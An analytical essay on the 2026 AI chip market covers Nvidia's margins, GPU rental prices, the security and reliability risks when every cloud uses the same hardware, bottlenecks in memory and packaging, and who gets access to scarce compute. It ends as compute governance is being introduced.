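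Newer chips paid off even faster for clouds that had some free to rent. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market summary, estimated in December that a cloud could earn back the price of a B200 in about nine months. Clouds that had already promised their B200s to customers at lower rents couldn't earn it back that quickly.

Nvidia's position is stronger because it gains in both kinds of market. Uniformity makes the clouds interchangeable without making other designers' chips a substitute for Nvidia's. Clouds that cut their rents to win customers still have to pay Nvidia's price for the next generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the B200's price was about three times what Google paid for the same computing capacity in TPUs.

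However, not all of Nvidia's profit comes from having a standard product, since any scarce part has been valuable. International Business Times' *NVIDIA's Record Quarter Confirms Chipmakers Are Winning the AI Boom* (2026) reported in August that shares in the memory maker Micron had risen 220 percent, while a fund of seven large technology companies had gained 4 percent. Micron's products are useful whichever company designs the accelerator.

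Companies that rent GPUs to sell AI services were in the worst position in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes GPU rents rising while cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic drove token prices down sharply. Users got cheaper answers, but standard chips were not the main reason.

By the end of November, the shortage showed signs of easing. Parekh reports that Anthropic had returned some of the chips it rented and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say startups were quietly looking for someone to take over their servers. Rents still had a long way to fall before customers got most of the benefit again, since at $11 SpaceX was charging more than four times what it costs a hyperscaler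 to own and run a GB300.

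## What is risked when clouds all offer the same chip?

The $2.36 an hour that a hyperscaler pays to own and run a GB300 includes a large profit for Nvidia. A cloud that can buy from only one vendor has little power to bargain that profit down. Its chip may also suit some jobs poorly, and any flaw in the chip affects most of its competitors too.

### Nvidia's profit in an hour of computing

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making and delivering a product. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from 73.4 percent a year earlier.

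The GB200 rack is a convenient product for turning this into an hourly figure. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 Superchip costs up to $70,000* gives an early estimate of $3 million for a rack with 72 GPUs. That is plausible next to the $3.9 million that Patel and Nishball thought a hyperscaler would spend in total, including networking and storage. If Nvidia earns its average margin on the $3 million:

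gross profit per GPU-hour = *$3,000,000 × 0.748 ÷ 72 ÷ hours in service*

Spread over five years of continuous use, Nvidia's gross profit on a GB200 comes to 71 cents an hour, and over four years it comes to 89 cents. A hyperscaler's cost of owning and running a GB200 was about $1.84 an hour in July 2026, so that profit made up roughly 39 to 48 percent of the cost.

Nvidia's estimated margin on the chip alone is slightly higher. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts it at about 80 percent of the price. That fits the price of $30,000 to $40,000 that Huang gave at Blackwell's launch, as reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO*. Memory accounts for $2,900 of the manufacturing cost and advanced packaging for $1,100, while the processor accounts for less than 15 percent. A rival with a similar design also has to buy memory and packaging, so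 it can undercut Nvidia mainly by accepting less profit.

Any vendor needs some gross profit to pay for research and staff, but Nvidia's operating expenses in the quarter were $9.2 billion, only 8 percent of its revenue. If Nvidia had settled for a gross margin of 50 percent on the rack, the owner's hourly cost would have been 26 to 32 percent lower.

Renters might not have received that saving. In November 2026, Spheron's *NVIDIA B200 Price 2026* (2026) advertised the B200, nearly the same GPU, at $10.17 an hour. Nvidia's 71 to 89 cents is less than a tenth of that. While chips are this scarce, a lower price from Nvidia would mostly increase the clouds' profits.

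### What a credible alternative is worth

A buyer can bargain if it has another supplier to turn to. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30 percent on its whole Nvidia fleet before deploying any TPUs, because it could threaten to buy them. Nvidia could have afforded this, judging by the calculation for the GB200 rack. But the estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's own cost model, and OpenAI's size would have earned it good terms anyway. OpenAI had also reportedly rented some TPUs earlier that year, so it may have done more than threaten.

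Nvidia's margin rose over the following year, so it shows no sign of such a discount. The estimate could still be right, because Nvidia's investments and loan guarantees can work like discounts without lowering the invoice price. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Competition might explain the drop, but so might expensive memory or the cost of starting production of Vera Rubin.

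Only a large buyer can make this threat convincingly, because the cost of adapting software is mostly fixed. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on Nvidia GPUs and could do the same work on TPUs for $700 million, plus $100 million to adapt its software. Nvidia would have to cut its price to about $800 million to keep that customer for the year. A startup that would need years to recover the cost of switching has no such leverage.

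A startup may not be able to get TPUs either. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google is selling more than 20 percent of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic. That excludes the hundreds of thousands Anthropic already rents from Google, and the many more Google has promised to rent to Anthropic and Meta. TPUs give a few very large companies a strong bargaining position with Nvidia, but Nvidia's other customers gain little unless it extends the same terms to everyone.

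### Matching the work to the chip

Anthropic gives two main reasons for running Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic (2026) wrote in April that it can "match workloads to the chips best suited for them", and that using several platforms makes Claude more resilient for customers who depend on it. In an October 2025 announcement, it also mentioned keeping strong partnerships across the industry.

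Anthropic makes these claims itself, in announcements of deals with Google, and neither announcement gives a figure for cost or reliability. The only statement about price and performance comes from Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, which sells TPUs. Anthropic may also have needed more computing power than any one supplier could deliver. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in early April.

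In the first outside inference tests of Google's Ironwood TPU, SemiAnalysis found that the chip delivered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300. If TPUs were that much cheaper for every job, a company should buy only TPUs, because a mixed fleet saves money only when different chips are cheapest for different jobs.

SemiAnalysis's July tests of GLM-5.3 found such a case, with Nvidia's GB300 cheaper for slow responses and AMD's MI355X cheaper for fast ones. Suppose a service produces half of its tokens at the slowest speed tested and half at the fastest:

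| Fleet | Cost per million slow tokens | Cost per million fast tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 only | $0.037 | $0.115 | $0.076 |
| MI355X only | $0.043 | $0.096 | $0.070 |
| Each chip on its cheaper job | $0.037 | $0.096 | $0.067 |

The mixed fleet costs 12.5 percent less than the all-Nvidia fleet, but only about 4 percent less than the all-AMD one, so most of the saving comes from choosing the better chip for the whole service. Reinforcement learning can gain more from a mixture, as Yan and colleagues found with two Nvidia chips.

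A company that spends $100 million a year on inference would save about $4 million by cutting that bill 4 percent. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, that pays for ten people to adapt and test every new model on a second platform. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and 4 percent of that is more than $270 million. Few other companies spend enough to justify three engineering teams, although coding agents may reduce the cost.

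Resilience depends on spare capacity. Suppose a service divides its work equally among three platforms, each 90 percent busy. If one fails completely, the other two can handle only 74 percent of normal demand, even if they can run the same models. Most customers would still get answers, which is better than a total outage. Using several platforms can also make smaller faults harder to trace, as Anthropic found in 2025.

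### One flaw in many clouds

GPU clouds are most alike in the software closest to the hardware. Customers can choose their own frameworks and models, but a cloud with Nvidia GPUs normally has to use Nvidia's firmware, which is software stored in the GPU itself, and Nvidia's drivers, which let an operating system control the GPU.

In July 2025, the security company Wiz published details of a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit. The toolkit gives GPU access to containers, which keep each program and its files separate from others on the same machine. An attacker could use the flaw to take over a server and reach other customers' data and models on it. The Hacker News (2025) reported Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37 percent of cloud environments. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025), a security notice from Amazon's cloud business, rated it critical.

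The 37 percent figure counts places where the flaw was present, whether or not attackers used it. The danger was greatest where customers shared a server. A developer that rented whole servers shared them with no one, so in this respect large training jobs were safer than small inference jobs. Uniformity also helped with the repair, since Nvidia could release one fix for everyone, but each cloud still had to install it.

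Attackers have since used flaws in Nvidia's drivers to break into NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, which disclosed the attack on 6 December 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), the attackers got into containers and a hypervisor in one region and installed malicious software. NHN found signs that some customers' virtual machines had communicated with outsiders, but it had not confirmed any theft of personal data.

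NHN didn't say which flaws the attackers used. *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (Security NEXT, 2026) reports that on 30 September Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU driver and virtualisation software and released updates. Nvidia rated 63 of the driver flaws as high severity. If the attackers used one of these, NHN had about two months to install the update before it logged the first attempt on 29 November. Many other clouds use the same drivers, yet NHN reported a break-in in only one of its regions. A shared flaw exposes every cloud that has it, but the damage also depends on whom the attackers choose and how quickly each cloud installs updates.

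Faults in the physical design are harder to fix. A software update could not replace the GB200's unreliable copper links in 2025, but developers could keep training on older Nvidia chips. A cloud that owns several generations of Nvidia chips therefore has some protection against a bad hardware design. It has less protection against a bad driver, because one Nvidia driver usually supports several generations.

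### The older argument about software monoculture

Security researchers debated similar risks two decades ago, when the common product was Microsoft Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) of cascade failures, in which an attack spreads from computer to computer because nearly all of them have the same weaknesses. The Nimda and Slammer worms had already spread this way. Geer and colleagues argued that spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns, but that it needs computers of a different kind to protect against an attack that can reach the spares too.

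The trade association that published the report had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the company's antitrust case, but it said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.

Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, called the extra risk of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty". Attackers prefer common targets, and infections spread faster among identical machines. Buyers can weigh their own risk against the product's convenience, but they have little reason to consider the risk their purchase adds for everyone else. A market can therefore become more uniform than its customers would choose if they decided together.

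The computer scientists Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, replied that the usual warning "oversimplifies and misleads". They had held a workshop in 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separates three kinds of attack:

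| What the attacker exploits | Effect of identical machines | Recommended defence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in how someone set up a machine | Safer, because experts can prepare one setup carefully | Use the same setup everywhere |
| Errors in the software itself | More dangerous, because one attack works on every machine | Vary the software automatically |
| Trust between machines on a network | Safer, because a mixture gives attackers more ways in | Make machines trust one another less |

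Automatic variation can mean placing a program's data at random positions in memory each time it starts. An attack that relies on particular positions will then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. Staff can still manage the machines as if they were identical, but an attacker can't count on each having the same memory layout. However, the defence works only some of the time, and a crash can also be serious.

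Bruce Schneier, one of the researchers behind the 2003 warning, later raised objections to it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he argued that one operating system secured by experts is much safer than two set up by less expert staff. He also thought that two kinds of system offered little real diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties that protect potato farmers in South America.

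GPU clouds get less benefit from uniformity than the Air Force could expect, because they share Nvidia's flaws but not one carefully prepared setup. Hundreds of companies use the same chips in machines they each set up separately, and SemiAnalysis's testers found serious security weaknesses at some of these companies.

Automatic variation can help protect drivers, but it can't rearrange the circuits in a finished chip. Crashes are also especially expensive in synchronous training.

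The comparison with worms is weaker, because Geer and colleagues thought cascades were most likely among ordinary users who knew little about security, whereas professional staff run GPU clusters. The attack on NHN is closer to a danger the Air Force workshop identified, which is that someone who takes over a hypervisor can control all the virtual machines running on it.

A company that buys chips from two vendors may still run much of the same software on both. PyTorch, vLLM and Kubernetes all work with several kinds of accelerator, so a flaw in one of them could affect both parts of a mixed fleet.

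### The arithmetic of a split fleet

Suppose each line of chips has a 2 percent chance every year of a fault that disables all of its chips, and that faults in different lines are independent. The 2 percent is only an illustration, because there is no good record of such faults from which to estimate the real risk. A company can use one line for its whole fleet or divide the fleet equally between two:

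| Result in one year | Uniform fleet | Evenly split fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Loses everything | 2% | 0.04% |
| Loses half | 0% | 3.92% |
| Loses nothing | 98% | 96.04% |
| Average share of the fleet lost | 2% | 2% |

If two chip lines each have an independent 2 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. The chance that exactly one fails is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.92 percent. Compared with relying on one line, splitting the fleet leaves the average loss the same, but makes a total loss fifty times less likely and some failure almost twice as likely.

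Splitting the fleet therefore reduces expected harm only if losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half. If *T* is the harm from losing everything and *H* the harm from losing half, the expected harm is 0.02*T* for the uniform fleet and 0.0392*H* + 0.0004*T* for the split fleet. The split fleet's expected harm is lower when *T* is greater than 2*H*, whatever the yearly chance of a fault.

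An inference service could easily meet that condition. If half its chips failed, it could postpone unimportant work and keep serving its main customers. Suppose this partial failure would cost it $10 million, while a complete shutdown would cost $50 million because customers would leave. Its expected yearly loss would be $1 million with a uniform fleet and $412,000 with a split one. The $588,000 saved would pay for only one or two engineers, so even this company might decide against a second platform.

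A developer that needs its entire fleet to finish a model by a deadline is in the opposite position. Losing half the chips would be about as bad as losing them all, so splitting the fleet would nearly double the developer's expected loss.

A mixed fleet can make a service more reliable, but it can also make a model's weights harder to protect from theft. If a developer keeps a full copy of the weights on each of two platforms, a thief has to break into only one. If each platform has an independent 2 percent chance of a break-in each year, the yearly chance of losing the weights rises from 2 percent with one platform to 3.96 percent with two.

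The benefit shrinks if both halves can fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in shared software. Suppose a quarter of the risk, or half a percentage point, comes from a common cause. The split fleet then has a 0.52 percent chance of losing everything, thirteen times the chance with independent faults. The two chip lines may also depend on the same factories, although a shutdown there would stop new deliveries without disabling chips already in use.

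The case for splitting is stronger for the world's computing as a whole. If half of all accelerators stopped working, users would give up their least valuable work first. Losing the other half would stop the most valuable work too, so a total loss would probably be more than twice as bad. But no single buyer gets the benefit of a more varied world supply, and each would have to pay for its own second platform.

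### Ideas that suit the common chip

Uniform hardware may also influence which ideas AI researchers pursue. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers knew the basic method for training them by the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only in the 2010s, after researchers started running them on GPUs. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and that a paper published the next year reported doing the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

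Some later evidence supports her. In 2019, Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google found that capsule networks, a proposed alternative to the usual networks for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but poorly on GPUs and TPUs, because engineers had tuned the existing kernels for other operations. Capsule networks may have had weaknesses of their own, so this doesn't prove that better kernels would have made them successful.

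Mamba is a clearer example of hardware affecting a design. It is an alternative to the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Its first version, in 2023, relied heavily on a calculation that GPUs' matrix units couldn't do. A year later, its inventors, Tri Dao and Albert Gu, simplified part of the mathematics so that most of the work became matrix multiplication, which those units could do. The new core layer was two to eight times faster, and the resulting model still competed well with transformers.

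But mixture-of-experts models are evidence that an idea can succeed on chips that suit it poorly. When Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published an influential version in 2017, they acknowledged that GPUs were much better at arithmetic than at choosing between different paths through a program, which such models have to do. The idea succeeded because it saved so much computation. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks now suit these models well, so hardware can also adapt to a successful idea.

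The theory is hard to test because nobody can count the good but slow-running ideas that researchers abandoned. A common chip also helps research by letting other scientists easily run published code and check the results. Nvidia's 91 percent share of the chips named in AI papers is consistent with both this benefit and the loss of good ideas.

More competition between today's large vendors would probably do little to change this. Google and Amazon also designed their accelerators, TPUs and Trainium, mainly to multiply large matrices. A researcher whose idea needs a very different kind of calculation could rent GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips and find that the calculation runs slowly on all of them.

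## Who gets chips when supply is short, and would more chip designs help?

Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips compete for space in the same factories as well as for customers. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of their processors, and three companies make their memory. When those factories are full, a buyer who switches to another design still has to wait for parts from the same suppliers.

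### From design to data centre

Nvidia and AMD design their own chips. Google works with Broadcom, while Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, gets help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI.

TSMC then prints the design onto silicon wafers and cuts them into dies, the bare processors. AI chips need its newest manufacturing processes, such as 5, 3 and 2 nanometres (smaller numbers are newer). Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for advanced processes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory.

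Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory stacks, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

TSMC makes a die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packages it about 8 weeks before. The delivered hardware must then be installed, which CoreWeave said took it about three months as of May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. So even when the factories have room, a new order takes at least four months to become usable computing power.

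### Which part is shortest

Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC has since been roughly doubling its capacity every year:

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026, forecast | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027, forecast | at least 200,000 |

TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites the 2026 forecast from the research firm TrendForce, which expected the gap between packaging supply and demand to shrink from about 20 percent to 10 percent that year. The 2027 figure is market talk that Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

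Packaging is still scarce enough that TSMC is considering charging 20 percent more for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The increase would hardly reduce demand, because packaging accounts for only about $1,100 of the cost of a B200. It would add about $220 to a chip that sells for at least $30,000.

TechSoda argues that memory is now the tighter limit, and SK Hynix's accounts support this. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 80 percent, compared with about 67 percent for Nvidia. Some of the profit came from ordinary memory, which is also scarce. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* explains that the three big makers have favoured high-bandwidth memory over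 other kinds.

More memory will take years to arrive. A new factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, and SK Hynix's planned plants are unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027. The company's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage, Roach reported in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (2026).

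The supply of processors used to be more flexible. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor dies. Phone and PC makers used much of the rest, so AI companies could get more dies by outbidding them.

That has become harder as AI chips move to the 3-nanometre process. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that capacity was short on both of TSMC's newest processes in the third quarter. In October TSMC told analysts that demand exceeded supply even after it had checked whether customers had the money, buildings and electricity to use the chips. It expected a tighter market in 2027, as 박 reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (2026). TSMC's second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra 3-nanometre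 factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*.

Memory is therefore the most likely limit in late 2026, with 3-nanometre processors close behind. The sellers of these parts have an interest in making them sound scarce, and by late October SK Hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. But customers have already signed contracts for much of the next two years' supply, which is stronger evidence of scarcity than a forecast.

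### What another design would add

If memory supply limits chip production, a new accelerator adds to total computing power only if it gets more work out of each gigabyte. The table shows how much computing power a million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory could support in different chips. The figures are not adjusted for differences between generations of memory.

| Chip | Memory per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents from a million gigabytes |
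|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 1.0 | 12,500 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 2.5 | 13,000 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2.5 | 8,700 |
| TPU v7 | 192 GB | 2.3 | 12,000 |
| Trainium2 | 96 GB | 0.66 | 6,900 |

Moving memory from B200s to Google's TPUs would slightly reduce the world's total by this measure. The B300 looks wasteful here, but the table leaves out the benefit of its extra memory for inference.

Having its own chip design, the TPU, has not stopped Google from buying Nvidia GPUs in large quantities. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst who says a shortage of TPUs forced it to. TSMC can shift capacity between customers, and Chen reports that it recently gave Amazon more 3-nanometre production. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall. One designer's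 share can grow only if others' shrink, but all of them can get more capacity while TSMC is expanding.

A chip design that avoids the scarce parts could add more to the supply. Groq's and Cerebras's chips don't need high-bandwidth memory, but serving a large model on them takes a lot of silicon, and advanced silicon is becoming scarce too.

More designs would also increase the number of chips made once the factories have spare capacity. Nvidia could then sell more chips by lowering its prices, and a strong rival would give it a reason to. During the shortage, competition mostly affects how the designers, clouds and customers divide the money.

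### Huawei's separate factories

Huawei's Ascend chips do add to the world's total, because they are mostly made outside this supply chain. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes processors for Huawei using an older process, because export controls keep the most advanced equipment out of China. The two supply chains are not fully separate, though. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese chip designer after a processor made by TSMC turned up in a Huawei accelerator.

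Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 112,500 Ascend chips in each of the first three quarters of 2024, equivalent to 45,000 H100s. For the last quarter of 2025, Voronoi counted 132,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei. That is almost three times as many, but only 3 percent of what all the designers in Voronoi's count shipped. The 2024 figures are rough, because Huawei doesn't publish the revenue that Epoch AI uses to estimate other companies' sales.

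Memory could limit Huawei even more than its American rivals. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US rules blocked such sales. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so 7 million would supply 875,000 chips, or about 675,000 H100-equivalents. That stockpile would last about five quarters at the late-2025 rate.

Huawei may have had other stocks, and it had to share the Samsung memory with other Chinese companies. Once those stocks run out, Huawei's output will depend largely on how quickly Chinese manufacturers learn to make high-bandwidth memory.

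### How companies reserve a place

Buyers secure scarce parts by committing money years ahead. By August 2026, memory makers had finished much of their negotiation over 2027 capacity, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines that print the circuits.

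*AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) describes five-year contracts with billions of dollars paid in advance. Micron has sold at least $150 billion of memory this way. Faisal also repeats a Wall Street Journal report that SK Hynix is sold out through 2029. In its October presentation, SK Hynix claimed only that long-term agreements covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Both could be true if the Journal's figure includes less formal promises.

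Nvidia raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer, which cites the company's filing. Nvidia's direct costs that quarter were about $29 billion, so at the same rate $390 billion would cover more than three years of production. The period will be shorter if sales keep growing.

A startup with a good chip design can't make commitments this large. Even if coding agents solved its software problems, it would still have to persuade TSMC and a memory maker to reserve capacity for a chip with no sales. The shortage therefore protects Nvidia from new designers, but much less from Google and Amazon, which can also commit tens of billions of dollars.

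The same process repeats when clouds buy from Nvidia and when developers rent from clouds. Each seller prefers customers who order early, pay in advance and stay for years. Nvidia can also choose which clouds to supply first, and it may try to influence whom they rent to, as the disputed partnership terms of 2026 showed.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Without Google's own TPUs and Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, the five companies' share at the end of 2025 would have been about 62 percent.

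Nvidia's latest sales suggest that chip ownership may be spreading again. In the quarter ending in October 2026, it sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion to AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the second group had almost tripled in a year, while hyperscale sales had risen by about 70 percent. However, Google and Amazon were also adding chips of their own, which don't appear in Nvidia's sales.

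OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and even Meta rents some, so a company's share of the chips in use can differ from the share it owns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory probably used less than half.

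Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements or to run smaller companies' models. The estimate is tentative, partly because Epoch AI had to guess how many delivered chips were running. Epoch AI guessed 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million sold.

The largest developers' share has probably grown since. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20 percent of the world's capacity and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. This illustrates how quickly the capacity left for everyone else could shrink, though the two companies might run out of money or available chips first.

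### Have neoclouds widened access?

Hundreds of neoclouds own GPUs that might otherwise have gone to hyperscalers, so a small customer can try to rent from many more companies. That helped most in 2024 and 2025, when clouds had spare GPUs and cut prices to rent them out.

In a shortage, many neocloud GPUs go to the same large customers that rent from hyperscalers. CoreWeave's customers include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. A cloud with a large loan to repay has good reason to prefer such customers. Neoclouds have made GPU ownership less concentrated, but small customers still depend on the capacity that the largest ones leave. Many clouds were sold out in early 2026.

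### A startup, a university group and a country

Renting 1,000 GPUs for a month means paying for 730,000 GPU-hours:

| Chip and price per hour | Cost of 1,000 for a month |
|---|---|
| Any GPU at $2.00 | $1.5 million |
| H100 at $2.74, completed rentals in October 2026 | $2.0 million |
| H100 at $2.95, late November 2026 | $2.2 million |
| B200 at $9.52, late November 2026 | $6.9 million |

A well-funded startup can afford $2.2 million to rent 1,000 H100s for one month, but it may not find a cloud willing to rent them for so short a time. If the cloud insists on a two-year contract at the same rate, with a quarter paid in advance, the startup would have to pay $13 million of the $52 million total before using any GPUs. That is about six times the price of the month it wanted. It could sublet the other months, but it would lose money if rents fell.

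A university group with a $500,000 grant could rent 1,000 H100s for one week, or a server with eight of them for more than two years. Eight GPUs are enough for many useful projects, such as studying small models or examining how finished open models work. A group that wants to test how a new training method behaves at large scale needs more GPUs, and it has no future revenue to offer a cloud provider.

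A mid-sized country has more money and better credit. Patel and Nishball estimated that a hyperscaler's GB200 racks cost $54,000 per GPU. At that price, 10,000 GPUs would cost about $540 million, before electricity and staff. They would provide 25,000 H100-equivalents, which is an eighth of one percent of the world's total at the end of 2025 and about one seventieth of what OpenAI had.

Such a country could train useful models and serve its hospitals, universities and government offices. It can attract suppliers by offering land, electricity and a long commitment, though some countries also need a US export licence. But its order is small compared with a hyperscaler's, so it has little power to get its chips sooner. It also needs people who can run a large cluster, since running it poorly could waste a fifth of the chip time it paid for.

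### What public schemes have provided

Some governments pay for computing power so that researchers and small companies don't have to compete for it on price. In January 2024, the United States began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines time on public supercomputers with contributions from technology companies. The pilot had supported more than 400 research teams by summer 2025.

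The task force that designed the full programme estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. If all of that went to renting H100s at $2.95 an hour, it would pay for about 17,000 GPUs running continuously. The real number would be lower, because the budget also covers data, training and staff.

The European Union had chosen 19 sites for its AI factories by October 2025. These support centres, built around public supercomputers, give startups and small companies free computing time. The fast application route offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 68 GPUs for a month. That much time would cost about $150,000 at the late November rate for an H100. It suits adapting an existing model better than training a large one, and companies that need more can apply through a slower route.

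India subsidises GPUs that private clouds own. By the end of 2025, its scheme offered about 38,000 of them at an average of around 65 rupees (roughly 75 cents) an hour each. At that price, 1,000 GPUs cost about $550,000 a month. That is a quarter of the market rent for H100s, but the average price also covers cheaper chips.

India's scheme has the clearest result. It allocated 4,096 H100s to the startup Sarvam, which released language models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights in February 2026. Sarvam might have found private funding otherwise, but few Indian startups could have rented that many GPUs at full price. The number of teams NAIRR supported is weaker evidence of what that scheme achieved, because it doesn't show how much computing each team got or what the team could have done without NAIRR.

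These schemes depend on the same factories as everyone else, so when governments buy or subsidise chips during a shortage, they mostly change who gets them. That can still be worthwhile if the market would otherwise leave out research with wide benefits. When prices rise, a scheme that pays part of the rent can fund fewer hours on the same budget. A government that bought its chips before the shortage doesn't have that problem until it needs to replace them.

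### Chips that stay in one company's cloud

Google and Amazon put much of the scarce memory and packaging into chips that, until recently, nobody else could own. If that supply went into Nvidia GPUs instead, any cloud could try to buy the GPUs. In-house chips narrow access in this respect. A neocloud can't buy Trainium chips, and a country that rents them depends on Amazon to keep them running.

The effect may be the opposite for customers who only want to rent. TPUs and Trainium cost their owners less per unit of computing than Nvidia's GPUs, so Google and Amazon can charge less and still make a profit. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, though this includes businesses' use of its Gemini models. It also gives some academics free time on TPUs, which university groups that write their programs in JAX can use with little extra work.

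Much of the capacity still goes to a few large developers such as Anthropic. Small companies benefit mostly by paying to use frontier models such as Claude or Gemini. They can do this without having their own chips, but it doesn't give them the means to train a competing model.

Selling TPUs to other clouds should widen access more than keeping them at Google. From 2027 customers will also be able to rent them from Oracle, and could switch providers without rewriting their software. Oracle's TPUs will need the same memory and packaging as Google's, so at first customers will gain another seller but not many more chips.

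## Does concentrated supply make AI easier to govern?

Governments that want to influence AI development have few physical things to act on. People can copy an algorithm or a finished model at almost no cost, but making an accelerator takes one of the world's most advanced factories. Compute governance means using control over computing hardware, or knowledge about it, to steer how companies develop AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that hardware suits this purpose better than data, algorithms or skilled people. Sastry and some of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, one of the companies such policies would affect.

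### Four properties of computing hardware

The argument depends on four properties, which Sastry and colleagues call detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration.

Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power. Amazon announced one with 20,000 H100s, which needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, at 10.2 kilowatts for each server of eight chips. In 2023, only about 140 data centres in the world were above 100 megawatts. A government can find most such sites from satellite images, building permits and power contracts, but it has to ask the owners what they run there, because a building's size and power use don't reveal whether the chips inside are training a model.

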